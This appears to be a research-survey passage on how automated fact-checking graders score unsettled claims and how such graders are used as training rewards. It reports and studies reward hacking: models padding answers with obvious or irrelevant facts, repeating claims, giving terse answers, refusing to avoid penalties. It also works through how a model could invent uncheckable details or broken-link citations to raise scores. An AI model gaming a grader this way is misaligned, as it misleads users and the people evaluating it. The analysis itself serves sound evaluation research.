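Wan, Tan and colleagues give the example of a claim that the global smartphone market grew 27% annually from 2010 to 2015. VeriScore's snippets gave growth rates for other periods, and its verdict was "not enough evidence". Their own grader, FaStfact, read the full pages and found a table of yearly sales, which rose from 297 million phones in 2010 to 1.42 billion in 2015. It marked the claim as refuted because growth varied from 59% in the first year to 14% in the last. The sales figures imply average growth of about 37% a year, which is a better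 reason to reject the claim.

Song and colleagues' results suggest that reading whole pages helps less often than this example implies. They read the full pages behind the snippets for 15 of their inconclusive claims and settled one. Two others were too vague to check. They ran further searches on the remaining 12 and found weak evidence against one and nothing decisive on the rest.

The annotators of FaStfact's benchmark found far fewer unsettled claims. They checked 400 answers using whole pages and, where necessary, their own searches. On average, about 76% of the claims in an answer had support and 8% were false. The evidence was insufficient for 9% and conflicting for 1%. The answers came from newer models and different questions, so the drop from 42% to about 10% does not measure the effect of reading whole pages. FaStfact removes claims that its verifier finds uncheckable, but like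 VeriScore, it counts insufficient and conflicting evidence against the model. More than half of the claims that it would count as unsupported in this benchmark were unsettled rather than false.

FaStfact also saves time by letting the model that extracts claims label them from memory, without a search, when it is confident enough. The model labeled about two thirds of the claims in GPT-4o's answers this way. The only source for those labels is the model's memory, which may be outdated, as described earlier.

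A rule that penalizes unsettled claims does not guarantee a strict score. In Wan, Tan and colleagues' comparison, graders that use snippets scored models too high, although their scores should be too low if thin snippets turn true claims into errors. The score based on human labels was 0.79. FaStfact gave 0.78, VeriScore 0.90 and SAFE 0.96, with the same language model running all three. The comparison does not show why the snippet graders' scores were too high. A judge may accept claims on weak evidence, as FActScore's did with Samuel Oboh, or easily supported duplicates may outweigh the claims that the grader wrongly rejects.

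### Raising the score with obvious claims

A model can offset unsettled claims with duplicates and trivia. If the Lind biography also contained five claims as trivial as "Lind is a person", ten of its thirteen claims would have support. Its precision would rise from 62.5% to 77%, but the bakery claim would remain and the text would be no more accurate.

In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed how easily a model can raise its factual precision by repeating an obvious claim. When the model wrote an ordinary biography of the French footballer Adil Rami, it scored 81.5%. When they instructed it to state something obvious about Rami and repeat it in different words, it scored 100%.

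They then trained models to write this way without special instructions. They wrote a few sample biographies by hand, some full of obvious facts and others full of repetition, and had Mistral-7B, a small language model, produce many more like them. They trained Mistral-7B and GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, on the generated biographies. The table shows the scores with and without CORE, the filter Jiang and colleagues propose as a remedy.

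| Biographies from | FActScore | FActScore with CORE | SAFE precision | SAFE precision with CORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% | 61.7% | 61.3% |
| Mistral-7B, trained on obvious facts | 83.0% | 36.2% | 84.8% | 29.6% |
| Mistral-7B, trained on repetition | 78.0% | 21.9% | 80.6% | 14.5% |
| GPT-2, trained on obvious facts | 82.2% | 0.7% | 70.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-2, trained on repetition | 35.4% | 5.4% | 36.0% | 4.4% |

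After training on obvious facts, GPT-2 beat the ordinary Mistral-7B on both unfiltered scores. Repetition did not work for GPT-2, perhaps because a model has to generate at least one true fact about a person before it can repeat it.

In another test, Jiang and colleagues took the supported claims from ordinary biographies, made about half of them false, and merged them into new biographies. The average FActScore fell from 54.0% to 47.7%. Adding six sentences of obvious facts raised it to 54.2%, and adding ten raised it to 57.0%. With CORE, the unaltered biographies scored 49.6% and the altered ones 41.0%, and no kind of padding they tried raised the altered biographies above 43.1%.

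CORE works between extraction and verification. It first weights each claim by how surprising it is. A model estimates the probability *q* that the claim is true, given only facts that hold for almost any subject, such as "this person is famous". The weight is −log *q*, so a claim with a probability of 95% has a weight of 0.05, and one with a probability of 1% has a weight of 4.6. CORE then picks the set of claims with the greatest total weight in which no claim implies another. It also excludes claims that follow from the generic facts. The grader verifies only the claims that remain. In one example, a repetitive text about Rami yields nine claims, of which eight have support. CORE keeps four, of which three have support, and the score falls from 89% to 75%.

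These experiments show that models can learn to inflate the score, but Jiang and colleagues gave them examples to imitate, so we can't tell whether models would learn to do this from the score alone. Amatya and colleagues provide stronger evidence that they would, because rewarding supported claims led to padded biographies. Jiang and colleagues tested whether CORE lowers the scores of bad text, but they didn't test whether its scores match human ratings, and they warn that it won't stop every trick.

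CORE does not solve the problem with the bakery claim and may make it worse. It selects for details that are hard to guess, and sources probably omit those more often than they omit someone's profession. Removing the obvious claims also makes each unsettled detail a larger share of the score.

### Obscure people and topics

ChatGPT's FActScore fell from 80% for the most frequently mentioned people to 16% for the least frequently mentioned. Part of the drop could come from gaps in Wikipedia rather than errors by the model. Min, Krishna and colleagues searched the whole web for support for 30 of ChatGPT's unsupported claims about rarely mentioned people, and found it for three. One of the three was about the title of a memoir by the campaigner Hibo Wardere, which Google Books lists but Wikipedia did not mention.

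So most of the drop was real. If a tenth of the claims that counted against ChatGPT were true, its accuracy on the least-mentioned people would have been about 24% instead of 16%, still far below 80%.

The same gaps matter more for a more accurate model. On these figures, Wikipedia supported about two thirds of the true claims (16 of 24), so a model that made no mistakes would score about 66% on obscure people. This ceiling is estimated from only 30 claims, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 90%. It also applies only to people with a Wikipedia page, because Min, Krishna and colleagues chose their subjects from Wikipedia. A grader limited to Wikipedia would reject nearly every true claim about someone without a page.

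A wider search raises the limit on scores but does not remove it, since less-known people also have fewer web pages. Human checkers can search more thoroughly, but automated graders may instead score too high. FaStfact's largest error was on biographies, which it scored at 0.68, compared with 0.52 based on human labels.

A model can raise its score by avoiding obscure people if the score ignores refusals. Suppose a model writes two biographies without errors, and Wikipedia supports 95% of its claims about a film star and 66% of its claims about a village doctor. Its FActScore is about 80%. If it declines to write about the doctor, its FActScore rises to 95%, because refusals don't count. VeriScore averages over every question and gives zero to an answer with no supported claims, so declining would limit the model to half of the maximum score. The model then has no reason to avoid the doctor,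 but a model that knows nothing about the doctor has a reason to guess.

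## Fact scores that keep unsettled claims apart

VeriScore labels contradicted and unsettled claims separately, but its final score, like FActScore's, counts both as errors. Other graders report the two separately or score them differently, and some of their rules favor claims that nobody can check.

### LLMpedia's three verdicts

*LLMpedia* describes an encyclopedia of about 1.3 million articles that three language models wrote from memory. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini wrote about a million of them. It started with an article on the American engineer Vannevar Bush, then wrote about the subjects linked from that article, and so on for up to six steps. Many of the subjects it reached have no Wikipedia article.

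To check an article, a smaller OpenAI model lists up to ten factual claims from it. A program then fetches the subject's full Wikipedia article, or up to three pages from a vetted list of 133 websites. It searches only for the subject's name, so the wording of the article being checked can't influence the evidence. The smaller model then marks each claim "supported", "refuted" or "insufficient".

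The judge may use "refuted" only when the evidence explicitly contradicts the claim. If the evidence does not address the claim, the judge must answer "insufficient". The instructions give the example of a claim that a school was founded in 1920. A source that gives 1850 refutes the claim, but one that says only that the school is in Paris and teaches art is insufficient.

The developers checked a random sample of 1,000 of GPT-5-mini's articles. The table shows the average shares per article.

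| Subjects | Supported | Refuted | Insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 567 with a Wikipedia article | 68.4% | 1.2% | 30.5% |
| 311 without one, checked against other websites | 57.6% | 0.6% | 41.8% |

The table leaves out another 122 subjects that had neither a Wikipedia article nor a usable page on the vetted sites. If all their claims counted as unsettled, the unsettled share for subjects outside Wikipedia would be 58% instead of 42%. Some claims are also unsettled only because the program looks up the subject and not the claim, so it misses support on other pages.

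According to *LLMpedia*, a judge without the silence rule treats missing evidence as contradiction, which inflates the share of claims counted as false. If the judge marked just one in ten of the insufficient claims about Wikipedia subjects as refuted, the refuted share would rise from 1.2% to 4.3%. A program also searches the judge's explanations for phrases such as "does not mention" and changes those verdicts from "refuted" to "insufficient". It changed 2.3% of the refuted verdicts.

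Other experiments confirm that judges make this mistake. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, two judges received evidence written for other claims, so they should have reached no verdict on any of the 300 claims. The smaller judge decided 43 claims and called 32 refuted. The larger one decided 21 and called 14 refuted. Most of these verdicts matched the correct label, so the judges may have relied partly on memory. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) found that about 30% of the errors sampled from a set of climate claims were confusions between "refutes" and "not enough evidence".

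Even with a strict rule, it is hard to tell whether sources contradict a claim or just don't cover it. A human reviewer who checked 99 of LLMpedia's verdicts on Wikipedia subjects agreed with 94% of those marked "insufficient" but only 82% of those marked "refuted".

### How many of LLMpedia's unsettled claims are false?

If the judge's verdicts are right, between 68% and 99% of the claims about Wikipedia subjects are true, depending on how many of the unsettled ones are true. *LLMpedia* calls the supported share, 68%, the "true rate" and notes that it is more than 21 points below scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with a complete answer key. That comparison treats every unsettled claim as an error, which the three verdicts were meant to prevent.

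LLMpedia's other main figure, precision, leaves out unsettled claims. GPT-5-mini's precision is 97.1% for subjects in Wikipedia and 98.3% for subjects outside it, so by this measure the model is slightly more accurate on the subjects that are harder to check.

The developers conclude that the model has a coverage problem rather than a hallucination problem. Their main evidence is that as articles go from two to six links away from Vannevar Bush, the supported share falls from 85% to 56% and the unsettled share rises from 14% to 43%, but the refuted share stays at about 1%.

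A steady refuted share doesn't show that the model invents no more about remote subjects, because sources probably contradict fewer of the false claims about them. At six links, the results would be the same in either of these cases:

- 90% of the claims are true. Wikipedia supports 62% of the true ones and contradicts 10% of the false ones.
- 60% of the claims are true. Wikipedia supports 93% of the true ones and contradicts 2.5% of the false ones.

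The first case is easier to believe, since a Wikipedia page on an obscure subject is unlikely to contain 93% of the true details a model might mention. But the results don't rule out that a fifth or more of the claims are false.

A comparison of the three models suggests that some of the unsettled claims were made up. The developers checked articles on 1,000 subjects that all three models had written about, using the same Wikipedia pages. Based on the published figures, about 10% of GPT-5-mini's claims were unsettled, and about 17% of those from Llama-3.3-70B, an older open-weight model. Gaps in Wikipedia can't fully explain the difference, because the gaps were the same for both. Llama may have included more true details that Wikipedia omits, but about three times as many of its claims were refuted as of GPT-5-mini's, so it probably also made more up.

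When GPT-5-mini listed information about a subject before writing about it, the share of unsettled claims fell from 6.0% to 3.4% and the share of refuted claims fell from 4.5% to 3.6%. When it reasoned for longer instead, both shares rose. The developers attribute the rise to extra speculative detail.

### OpenAI's graders that search the web

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes two graders that can look claims up online. One checks long answers to questions from public benchmarks, including the biographies from FActScore. OpenAI's o3 model lists the relevant claims in an answer, without repeats. A second copy of o3 receives the claims in batches of ten, runs up to three searches for each, and marks each claim "true", "false" or "unsure". Under its instructions, which the card prints in full, it should choose "unsure" if the claim is ambiguous or the evidence is inconclusive.

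The card does not say how claims graded "unsure" affect the reported error rate. OpenAI says it follows FActScore in reporting error rates by claim, which suggests that unsure claims count as errors, but the instructions suggest otherwise because they require evidence of a contradiction before the grader marks a claim false.

Whether unsure claims count as errors can change how large an improvement looks. OpenAI reports that gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, made over five times fewer factual errors than o3. If false claims fell from 10% to 2% while unsure claims stayed at 10%, the error rate would fall fivefold under a rule that ignores unsure claims, but only from 20% to 12% under a rule that counts them as errors.

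If a model without web access declines to answer by saying something like "no reliable information is available on the web", the grader is instructed not to count the statement as an error, even if it is false. Otherwise the model could lose points for a clumsy way of saying "I don't know".

The other grader checks answers to prompts that represent real ChatGPT conversations. It looks for major and minor factual errors, and OpenAI reports the number of correct claims per response alongside the error rates:

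| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The last column is useful because a model can lower its error rate by making fewer claims. The reasoning model made about 6% fewer correct claims than o3, a small loss next to its 65% lower error rate. The tradeoff was less favorable for gpt-5-main, the faster version, which had a 26% lower error rate than GPT-4o but made 13% fewer correct claims. However, if "correct" means only that the grader found no error, the last column also includes unsettled claims.

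When people independently assessed claims that this grader had extracted, they agreed with it 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tends to correctly identify more errors than people do. That is plausible, since a model can search at length for a small mistake, but OpenAI does not report in the card how many disagreements the grader got right.

The card also omits how many of the claims in this check were false, which makes the 75% agreement hard to interpret. If people had marked 10% of the claims as wrong, a grader that accepted every claim would have agreed with them 90% of the time. The 25% disagreement rate is also roughly two to six times the rates of incorrect claims in the table. The ranking of the models may still be right if the grader makes similar mistakes with each, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

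A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) described a similar grader with three harder sets of prompts. One set represents fact-heavy conversations, another comes from conversations in which users had flagged errors, and the third contains difficult medical, legal and financial questions. GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on all three.

The card defines the error rate as the percentage of claims "identified as having a factual error" and describes no category for unsettled claims. Read literally, this definition gives the model the benefit of the doubt, because a claim that the grader can't settle counts toward the total but not as an error. If an answer has ten claims and one is wrong, adding ten details that no website mentions would cut its error rate from 10% to 5%. The card's other measure, the share of responses with at least one error,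 would not change. Neither measure includes the number of correct claims, which in the GPT-5 card gave readers some way to tell whether a model had reduced its errors by saying less.

The GPT-5.6 results no longer describe OpenAI's strongest system, because the company has since released a newer model, covered in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

### NewsBench: true unless contradicted

*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) tests models on politics and current events. Experts with fact-checking experience label a claim "false" only if evidence clearly contradicts it, and "true" otherwise, even if it is ambiguous. They judge each claim by what was known on the date of the answer.

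This suits some news questions, because early reports are incomplete and informed people can disagree about what happened. A grader that required firm support would often penalize reasonable answers. But the experts found the distinction hard to apply. Their agreement was 0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most disagreements were about how strict to be. For example, they could reasonably differ on whether "most states" openly say that the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem.

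The automated judge was stricter than the experts and often rejected claims they had accepted. A senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 of these cases and found that in 60% of them, the judge was right or had found a real ambiguity. One answer, for instance, said that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile program had expired when some remained. This partly supports OpenAI's view that a grader can catch errors people miss, but about 40% of the reviewed rejections had no such justification.

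As of May 2026, the judge marked 0.85% of GPT-5.5's claims as false, compared with 4.3% of Claude Opus 4.7's. Since the only other label is "true", a reader can't tell how many of GPT-5.5's remaining claims had support and how many merely lacked evidence against them.

A model could exploit this rule by inventing details about obscure events. If it made up a remark by a junior diplomat at a closed meeting, probably no source would contradict it, so the claim would presumably count as true. The benchmark's separate score for source quality might not penalize the invention either. That score is based on the type of source and whether a state controls it, and Wilde and colleagues don't plan to deduct points for fabricated sources until a later version. An invented journal article could therefore pass as a scholarly source.

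### Partial credit in Nomad

*Nomad* (Jia, Kamboj and colleagues, 2026) gives unsettled claims part of a point. The system it describes explores a collection of documents without a specific question from the user and writes reports with citations. A judge checks each factual claim against the sources cited for it, and the report's factuality score is the average of the claims' scores.

| What the judge finds | Score |
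|---|---|
| At least one cited source fully supports the claim | 1 |
| The best cited source partly supports it | 0.5 |
| The claim has no citation | 0.3 |
| The cited sources can't be retrieved | 0.25 |
| The cited sources don't support the claim | 0 |

Jia and colleagues explain that a missing citation or an unavailable source is not direct evidence against a claim, which is a good reason to treat such claims differently from contradicted ones. But a claim scores zero, just as a contradicted one does, if its source opens and doesn't mention the matter. A writer who doubts that a page supports a claim would therefore score higher by deleting the citation, which guarantees 0.3, or by citing a broken link, which gives 0.25. If partial support is unlikely, citing a readable page is better than citing nothing only when the page has more than a 30% chance of supporting the claim.

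Nomad's separate check on numbers reverses part of this order. A figure with no citation scores zero, but a figure whose cited sources can't be retrieved scores 0.1, even if the system made up the link.

Partial credit still discourages most fabrication because the factuality score is an average. Adding a claim worth 0.25 raises a report's score only if that score is below 0.25, so it would lower a score of 0.8.

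When a check on a citation fails, a benchmark can give full credit or none instead of partial credit. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese legal research reports, multiplies several scores for each citation, including one for whether the report represents the source faithfully. If the grader can't judge faithfulness, perhaps because it lacks the necessary text, that score is 1 and doesn't lower the citation's total. A label that the scoring program doesn't recognize gets 0, which makes the total 0.

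### Publishing the unsettled share

To compare how these rules handle fabrication, suppose an answer makes ten claims. The sources support nine and contradict one. The model then adds five invented details about obscure matters, each with a link that doesn't open, and the grader finds no evidence for or against them.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| LLMpedia's supported share | 90% | 60% |
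| LLMpedia's precision | 90% | 90% |
| False-claim rate in NewsBench, or in the GPT-5.6 card read literally | 10% | 6.7% |
| Nomad's factuality score | 90% | 68% |
| Unsettled share | 0% | 33% |

The five invented details improve the false-claim rate, leave precision unchanged, and lower the other two scores. If the details were true but undocumented, every score would be the same. So none of the rules can identify fabrication here, but a reader can at least see from the unsettled share that a third of the answer is unchecked.

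Reporting the unsettled share also lets readers recalculate a result under a different rule. *LLMpedia* compares its own articles with those in Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia, on 1,000 of Wikipedia's most heavily edited subjects. Checked against Wikipedia, 86.0% of LLMpedia's claims were supported, 0.8% were refuted and 13.3% had insufficient evidence. The corresponding figures for Grokipedia were 79.1%, 1.8% and 19.1%. LLMpedia leads by about 7 points if unsettled claims count as wrong, and by about 1 point if they are left out or count as right.

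Even a lead under all three rules does not prove that LLMpedia is more accurate, because Grokipedia would come out ahead if most of its unsettled claims were true and most of LLMpedia's were false. Grokipedia's articles are more than three times as long on average, so they may contain more true details that Wikipedia leaves out.

The unsettled share depends on the grader as well as the answer, so readers need to know how reliable the grader is. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), two automated checkers examined the same 2,000 claims from Reddit's AI search tool. One found no support for 28.8% of the claims, and the other found none for 11.0%. They agreed that a claim was unsupported in only 8.7% of cases. Both found the highest unsupported rate in finance, so comparisons between topics may be more reliable than the percentages.

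Some automated systems barely recognize missing evidence. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) notes that no system in a recent fact-checking competition scored above 0.1 on claims with insufficient or conflicting evidence. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) recommends publishing how often a grader wrongly supports or refutes claims that its evidence can't settle, and testing graders on the kinds of gaps in evidence they will meet in practice. For example, a scientific abstract that is on topic but doesn't settle the claim may be a harder test than a page about something else.

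The most direct way to estimate how many unsettled claims are true is to have people check a random sample of them. Suppose they settled 100 of LLMpedia's unsettled claims about Wikipedia subjects and found 80 true. We could then estimate that about 93% of all its claims about those subjects are true, give or take 2 or 3 points, instead of anywhere from 68% to 99%. Checking 100 claims would cost about $750 at the $7.50 per claim that Niwa and colleagues paid, although some claims would probably remain unsettled even after a careful search.

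## Training models against checkers with incomplete sources

Several research teams have turned claim checkers into training rewards, and they chose different rules for claims that the retrieved documents don't settle.

### From a verdict to a changed model

Most of these experiments use GRPO, the training algorithm described earlier. One round works like this:

1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, typically four or eight.
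2. A program retrieves documents that may bear on the answers.
3. A checker, usually another language model, compares each answer with the documents and gives it a reward.
4. The training program compares each reward with the group's average, then makes above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely.

In the last step, only differences in reward within a group matter. If every answer gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt, however high or low the reward is.

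Developers usually also subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model, so training tries to maximize

reward − *β* × drift

Drift here is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's word probabilities have moved from their starting values. The larger *β* is, the more the model keeps its original behavior, including its skills, and the less training can change it to increase the reward.

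### VeriScore as a reward

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, with a reward built on VeriScore. VeriScore counts unsettled claims as unsupported. It took about two minutes to check an answer, which is too slow for training, so the researchers ran its steps in parallel and cut the time to under five seconds.

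Let *F* be the number of supported claims in an answer and *T* the number of all its claims. The reward is

*F*/(*T* + 1) + *λ* log(1 + *F*) + *μ* × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

The first term is factual precision, with 1 added to avoid dividing by zero. The second rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance and general quality. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

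The extra terms are there because precision alone is easy to raise. An answer with one safe fact scores about as well as an answer with fifty correct ones, and takes far less knowledge to write. Rewarding detail fixes this but encourages the model to add off-topic facts. In an early run, someone asked the model "Who is Leon Wildes?" It replied that Wildes was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

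Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained versions of the model with different combinations of terms. The table gives averages over six test sets. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward terms | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
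| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (*λ* = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (*λ* = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (*λ* = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The model with the highest precision had the lowest win rate in GPT-4o's comparisons, because it filled its answers with general statements that had little to do with the question. Adding the relevance term to its reward raised the win rate from 36.9% to 51.8% but lowered precision by about 7 points. The tradeoff was better without the detail term, where adding relevance raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4% and lowered precision by less than 2 points. The reward for the paper's main model uses only precision and relevance.

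Even without the detail term, the trained models gave more supported facts than the original model. The 1 in the denominator may have contributed because, as Amatya and colleagues point out, it makes the first term rise with the number of claims when precision stays the same. If 70% of the claims have support, an answer with 10 claims gets 0.64 and one with 40 gets 0.68. GRPO acts on differences this small.

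The detail term also strengthens the incentive to guess. If 30 of an answer's 40 claims are supported, adding another claim raises the expected reward under the first term alone only when its chance of support is above 73%. Including the detail term with *λ* at 0.1 lowers that threshold to about 65%. This fits the table, where the heavier weight on detail increased the number of both supported and unsupported claims.

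The test also used VeriScore, in its original version, and nobody checked the answers by hand. A grader that penalizes unsettled claims rewards a model both for making up fewer claims and for favoring claims that search results happen to cover, so either change could explain the rise in precision from 45% to 68%.

### Three rewards for one biography

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, proposed a simpler reward, which they call a *binary retrieval-augmented reward*. It is 1 if the checker finds no contradiction between the answer and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. The checker is instructed to give full marks to an answer with information that the documents lack, as long as they don't contradict it, so this reward doesn't penalize claims that the documents can't settle.

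They compared it with a VeriScore reward, which is the share of claims that are supported, and with a variant that uses the share that are not contradicted. The invented biography of Marta Lind shows how the three differ. VeriScore's filter removes its opinion about the library, leaving seven claims. The documents support five, contradict one (the birth year), and leave one unsettled (the bakery job).

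| Version of the biography | Supported share | Uncontradicted share | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 71% | 86% | 0 |
| With seven obvious, supported facts added | 86% | 93% | 0 |
| Without the birth year | 83% | 100% | 1 |
| Without the birth year, but with five invented details that no document covers | 45% | 100% | 1 |
| Only "Lind is an architect" | 100% | 100% | 1 |

Padding raises both shares because it dilutes the error, but the binary reward stays at 0 until the model removes or corrects the birth year.

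The binary reward also differs from the deferring grader in the earlier calculation, which gave a point for each claim it could not refute. The binary reward is at most 1 for the whole answer, so an invented detail can't raise it above that, though the detail doesn't lower the reward if the documents don't address it.

The reward encourages accuracy more strongly when the documents can refute more of the false claims. Suppose an answer makes 20 independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, and earns the reward only if the documents contradict none of them. If the documents contradict every false claim, the answer has a 36% chance of earning the reward. If they contradict 40% of false claims, the chance is 67%, and if they contradict only 10%, it is 90%, which leaves the model little to gain from more care.

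A stricter binary reward that required support for every claim would probably have taught the model very little. The test documents supported fewer than a quarter of the claims in the original 8B model's biographies. Nearly every answer would have scored 0, so GRPO would have had almost no differences in reward to learn from.

### What the binary reward changed

Chen, Asai and colleagues trained two small reasoning models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with 8 billion and 4 billion parameters. The prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models. A larger Qwen3 model checked each whole answer for contradictions with the eight most relevant passages. Because it didn't split the answer into claims, it processed two to four times as many answers in a given time as VeriScore.

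The table shows the results for the 8B model. AlpacaEval uses a judge to rate answers to general requests.

| | Original model | VeriScore reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate, long answers | 61.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| Error rate, biographies only | 76.2% | 51.7% | 45.8% |
| Error rate, short answers | 60.6% | 42.3% | 27.6% |
| AlpacaEval score | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| Average of ten skill tests | 61.6 | 59.6 | 62.2 |

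The two rewards performed almost equally (29.5% and 29.2%) on the other set of long answers, which covers varied and often rare subjects, so the binary reward's small lead on long answers comes from the biographies. Its lead was larger on the 4B model (37.7% against 46.9%).

The biographies became much shorter. The average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. Nearly all the claims the model dropped were ones the test documents did not support.

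On short questions, "I don't know" earns the full reward because it contradicts nothing. An answer can never earn more, so a model that only maximized reward would decline whenever it had any doubt. The trained model declined less often than that, turning down 55% of the questions in PopQA, a set about people and things of varying fame. Wrong answers fell from 71% of all questions to 27%, while right answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. When the instructions required an answer, accuracy was about the same as before training (20.6%, compared with 20.2%), so training had changed when the model answered more than what it could recall.

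Answering and declining receive the same reward, so the penalty for drift is what pushes the model to keep answering. Limited training presumably helped too. Chen, Asai and colleagues planned to stop any run in which a score on one of the ten skill tests fell by more than 10%. They used the same tests to show that the binary reward preserves skills, so the scores are not fully independent evidence of that.

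### How the models exploited each reward

A poor answer could still score well under each reward. Under the VeriScore reward, the model added correct but irrelevant facts and replaced specific details with general statements that were hard to get wrong. This accounts for much of the fall in its AlpacaEval score. The comparison may be unfair, though, because the VeriScore reward, as Chen, Asai and colleagues describe it, has no relevance term. Such a term fixed the same problem for Chen, Kulikov and colleagues.

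When the reward was the share of uncontradicted claims, a failed search didn't push the model in a wrong direction, because every answer got the same reward if all the retrieved documents were irrelevant. But the model again learned to add true statements of little relevance, and its AlpacaEval score dropped.

Two other variants did no better. When the checker rated factual accuracy from 0 to 10, the model learned to write in styles that scored well. A pass-or-fail reward based on VeriScore, with the pass mark at 50%, was also sensitive to style. Training against a judge of general quality raised the error rate on long answers to 65.4%. In one example, correcting a factual error raised that judge's score by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale.

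When the penalty *β* was 0.001, the model exploited the binary reward by writing brief, uninformative answers that rarely contradicted anything. Raising *β* to 0.003 prevented this. The published settings are puzzling because they list 0.001, the value blamed for the short answers, for the main 8B run. The 4B run used 0.003, so the test of different penalties may have been on the smaller model. A developer can't find the right value by watching the reward, because it would be high even as the answers got shorter.

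The binary reward stopped counting unsettled claims as errors and gave each answer a single all-or-nothing verdict. The variant based on uncontradicted claims made only the first change and still failed, so leniency toward unsettled claims can't explain why the binary reward protected the model from padding. The all-or-nothing verdict is the more likely reason.

### Missing documents in training and in the test

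Before training, Chen, Asai and colleagues dropped every prompt for which they had found fewer than three documents, because sparse evidence often can't show whether an answer is right. This was a sensible way to make training more efficient, because when the documents cover nothing, all the answers earn 1 and the model learns nothing. But it also excluded the subjects on which most claims would have been unsettled.

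The documents had another gap because the researchers, to save time, collected them in advance by searching for the text of an existing answer to each prompt. A model in training will make claims that the existing answer doesn't, and the documents are less likely to cover those. For some claims in training, the documents may have contradicted only one falsehood in ten, which was the hardest case in the earlier calculation, but nobody measured how often this happened.

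Unlike the reward, the test counted every unsupported claim as an error, even if nothing contradicted it. The 45.8% error rate on biographies is therefore the share of claims that lacked support, not the share that were false.

The mismatch is useful because the test counts inventions as errors even when the documents don't mention them. If training had taught the model to replace inventions that the documents refute with ones they don't mention, the test would have counted the replacements as errors. Instead, the number of unsupported claims per biography fell from about 21 to 5. The model probably can't predict which of its doubtful claims the documents will contradict, so it learns to leave out doubtful claims in general. It is unclear whether that would hold after much longer training, or for a model that can tell which subjects are poorly documented.

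### Other teams' reruns

Neither method has reproduced well so far. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, trained several models with both rewards as a comparison for a method of their own. They scored the results with VeriScore on five test sets:

| Model and reward | Precision | Recall | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | 60.2 | 79.4 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, VeriScore reward | 60.3 | 78.0 | 65.2 |
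| Qwen3-8B, binary reward | 62.7 | 76.2 | 65.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 62.9 | 67.7 | 61.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, VeriScore reward | 63.0 | 80.6 | 68.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, binary reward | 62.6 | 81.0 | 68.1 |

Qwen3-8B hardly changed. On biographies, where Chen, Asai and colleagues had seen the error rate fall by 30 points, Qwen3-8B's precision fell by one point under both rewards. Llama-3.1-8B improved overall, but only because it gave more supported facts; its precision did not change.

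Researchers usually tune a comparison method less than their own, so the original results may still be right for the original settings, though they seem sensitive to those settings.

Luo and colleagues use VeriScore to label training examples rather than to reward answers. They label each step in a model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable, have GPT-5 rewrite the final answer to rely on the reliable steps, and train the model on the result. Qwen3-8B's precision rose to 70.8 and its recall fell to 73.1. Because VeriScore supplies the labels, a reasoning step full of true but undocumented claims would count as unreliable, and the model would learn to leave those claims out.

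Amatya and colleagues reused the reward from *Learning to Reason for Factuality* with a tenth of the original training. Precision on biographies rose from 35.8% to 36.9%, while the number of supported claims per biography fell from 12.1 to 10.9. They treat this as a finding about small training budgets, not a refutation of the earlier paper.

They also reran KnowRL, a method for short questions that gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for an error. With these scores, answering has a higher expected score than declining only when the model is more than two thirds sure. Runs with the learning rate in the released code collapsed into refusals, as did runs that skipped an initial stage of ordinary training on examples. The released KnowRL model declines most SimpleQA questions, and its published score rose partly because the metric ignores refusals.

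### Rewards that set some claims aside

Some newer rewards treat the lack of a source as a separate case. *Thomson* (2026) describes a training reward that labels a claim "uncited" if none of the evidence supports it. The checker then tests whether the claim follows from others that the answer has already established. For example, George Harrison's age at an album's release follows from his birth date and the release date, if both are sourced. This step can save claims that strict graders often reject by mistake, but it can't help with an isolated fact that no source mentions.

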